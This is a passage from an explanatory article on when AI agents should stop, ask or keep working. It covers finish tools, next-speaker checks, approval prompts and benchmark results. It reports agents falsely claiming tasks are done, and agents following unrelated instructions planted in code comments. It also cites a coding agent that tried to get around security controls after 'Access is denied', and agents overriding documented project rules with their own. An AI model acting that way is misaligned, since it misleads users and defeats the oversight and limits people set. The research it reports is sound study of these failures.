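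An explicit finish tool lets the harness check the work before ending the run. Joshi points out that the harness can look for unfinished background work at that point, but that no such check can run if plain text ends the turn. A check like that might have caught the AutoResearchEval agent that started a forecasting job, said it would look at the results and ended its run. In the agent described in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), the first call to finish only brings up a checklist, which requires the model to reread the task, identify the smallest set of files that must change and confirm that it caused no other side effects. A second call ends the run.

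A finish tool doesn't help if the model is wrong about whether it has finished, as in many of the incomplete BABA-Bench runs. Wang and colleagues describe a telephone support agent whose customer needed a connection of at least 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5 and declared the task done.

They also compared two ways of ending a run, using eight models on 12 scenarios with six attempts each. One ended the run when the model made no tool call, much as Codex does. The other used a progress marker that the model had to write. The setup with the marker completed 13.0 percentage points fewer tasks (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 19.4). There, 1.6% of runs stopped because the model reported completion too early, and 22.7% because the marker was missing. The two setups also had different instructions, so the loss isn't purely due to the stopping rule. But the result shows that requiring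 an explicit signal can make an agent less reliable if the model often omits it. A harness that reminded the model when the marker was missing might recover some of those runs.

Newer models make a different mistake with such markers. In customer-service conversations, GPT-6 Astra correctly reported unfinished work every time, once the researchers removed extra formatting from its replies. After the task was complete, it said so only 48.1% of the time, and all of its wrong reports named an earlier stage. A harness that waited for this model to report completion would often tell it to continue a task it had already finished.

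Requiring evidence that a task is complete seems to work better than relying on the model's own report. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested a method that requires such evidence before an agent can stop. From checkpoints where work remained, an ordinary controller stopped without this evidence in 40 of 66 runs, and the new method never did. On three new kinds of fault, the ordinary controller did so in 6 of 18 runs and the new method in none, with almost the same number of properly supported completions. The paper cautions that the lower rate "is not free". The method also needs a way to verify completion, which is easier to find for a failing software test than for a request to improve an essay.

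### A check on who should speak next

Google built a more conversational remedy into Gemini CLI, its coding agent. Weaxs (2025), in *GEMINI-CLI Settings Parameter Details*, a developer's account of the settings, explains that the model might occasionally end before its work is complete. To prevent this, a next-speaker check applies three rules:

1. If the last message is a tool result, the model should continue.
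2. If the last message is an empty one from the model, the model should continue.
3. Otherwise, a second model, by default a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the exchange and decides whether the agent should continue.

The check resembles the turn-taking rules of Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, with a separate model judging whose turn it is. Unlike the Codex stopping rule, it can distinguish "I'll run the tests now" from "All the tests pass", although neither contains a tool call. But it requires an extra model query, and a wrong decision could end a job early or restart a finished one.

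Gemini CLI skips the check by default, according to its current configuration reference, which doesn't give a reason. Newer models may need the check less often, or it may have restarted too many finished agents. The check's effect on how often agents stop early is unknown.

Anthropic's remedy, described earlier, is to avoid adding text directly after a tool result. This changes the model's input but not the stopping rule.

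### Talking without stopping

Some software lets an agent ask a question without handing back control. OpenAI describes a tool called `request_user_input_async`, which developers can add to applications that use GPT-6.2. The model sends its question through a tool call and continues with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. For example, an agent building a website can ask which of two logos to use and write the contact page while it waits. In the basic Codex loop, asking the same question in plain text would stop work on the contact page too.

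Gemini CLI's *Model steering (experimental)* describes a mode that lets a user type a correction while the agent is working. The software briefly acknowledges the correction and passes it to the model at its next step. Because the user has already received a reply, the model doesn't have to choose between replying politely and making its next tool call.

### The cost of pushing agents to act

An agent that is eager to act may also do things that nobody asked for. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, removed necessary information from the instructions of 89 command-line tasks and put it somewhere the agent would probably come across it, such as a code comment. Beside it they placed an unrelated instruction, for example to create a marker file. They scored each model with

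T = U × R,

where U is how often the agent completed the task after seeing the useful information, counting only tasks it could solve with full instructions, and R is how often it ignored the unrelated instruction after seeing it.

GPT-5.5 had the highest U of the ten models, at 85%, but an R of only 27%, which gives a T of 23%. It often did both the user's task and the unrelated one. Claude Opus 4.7 had a U of 77% and an R of 94%, for a T of 72%. The two models had solved similar shares of the original tasks (73% and 70%), so an agent can be capable without following every instruction it finds. Mavali and colleagues didn't vary how strongly the prompt told agents to keep going, so their results don't show that persistence prompts cause overreach. They do show that an agent can overreach and still score well on task completion, the usual measure of such prompts.

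The unrelated instructions in that benchmark were harmless. The paper cites a more worrying case from an OpenAI report, in which a coding agent received the message "Access is denied" during a legitimate task. The agent inferred that security controls might be in its way and tried to get around them, when it should have treated the refusal as a limit.

### When asking is right

An agent told not to ask questions has to work out anything its instructions omit. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 100 sessions between real users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Human annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements before the user stated them.

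According to the paper's summary, the agent could have inferred these requirements from the project. But the annotators used a broader definition that also included errors and results from the work so far, so some of the evidence didn't exist when the agent received its first instruction. The annotators also knew what the user asked for later, which may have made the missing requirements seem more obvious than they were.

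In the 44% of sessions with a complete first instruction, an opening question about missing requirements would only have caused delay. In the others, the agent could have found about half of the missing requirements by looking, so it should investigate before asking. The other half, about 48% of the later requirements, had to come from the user. The share of sessions that needed a question may be different, because one session can contain many requirements. A question at the start also wouldn't always have helped, since people sometimes discover what they want only after seeing a first version.

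One of the paper's examples shows why an agent should investigate first. A shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that most timed-out payments had gone through, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice. Reading the logs would reveal this problem, but asking the owner whether to add the retry would not, because the owner doesn't know about it.

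Current models often fail to make such inferences. Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project. The table lists five of the models and the share of tasks in which each met all the requirements.

| Model | Complete instruction | Partial instruction, first attempt | Partial instruction, up to four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
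| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% |

After each failed attempt, a simulated user described what had gone wrong in practice, such as a double charge. This feedback helped, but no model matched its own score under complete instructions. The partial-instruction runs used a prompt to treat the user's messages as evidence about what the project needed. In the eight strongest models, this prompt raised the average share of requirements met on the first attempt by 16 to 34 points over a prompt to carry out the instructions literally. By the reasoning used for GPT-4.1, the models already had part of the ability to infer requirements. The remaining gap suggests a limit in the models themselves that an instruction to keep working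 is unlikely to remove.

Making the agent plan first didn't help either. In a two-phase version, three models could investigate and ask questions but couldn't edit anything until they had written a plan. Their success rates stayed the same or fell, often because they stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

Researchers could use the same sessions to measure needless replies directly. Before counting requirements, the annotators discarded user messages that only confirmed something, such as "continue" or "yes". Users type these messages when an agent stops to offer the next step. For each discarded message, researchers could check whether the agent already had permission and a useful tool call available when it stopped.

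### Stopping before an irreversible step

Whether an agent should wait for an answer also depends on what a mistake would cost. It should ask and wait if

p × L > c,

where p is the probability that its best guess is wrong, L is the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and c is the cost of waiting. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the user would prefer a different name for a file, and renaming it takes a minute. The expected loss is six seconds, so an agent working overnight shouldn't wait until morning to find out. If the same agent has a 1% chance of deleting the only copy of a company's accounts, it should wait. Irreversible actions usually have a high L, while a tool for asking questions during the work reduces c.

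This matches most of OpenAI's advice. The GPT-5.5 guide suggests asking only if a missing detail would significantly change the result or if guessing would be risky, and keeping the question narrow. The GPT-6.2 prompts tell the model to persist but to stop before irreversible or destructive actions.

It makes sense to fix some stopping points in advance instead of leaving them to the agent's estimate of p, because an agent can be confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs and found that in 25 the agent had replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own, then defended it through later attempts. Such an agent would see little reason to ask, but a required stop gives a person the chance to prevent the error. OpenAI's sample prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex contains rules of this kind. It forbids commands that discard a user's changes unless the user has requested or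 approved them, and it tells the model to stop immediately and ask if it notices unexpected changes.

The harness can pause an agent for approval without relying on the model to request it. By default, Gemini CLI prompts the user for approval before it executes tools. Users can approve file edits automatically, but they can turn on automatic approval of everything only from the command line. The agent makes the tool call, and the software holds it until the user decides. Developers can therefore train or prompt an agent to reply less often and still give people a veto over its most consequential actions, as long as someone is there to use it.
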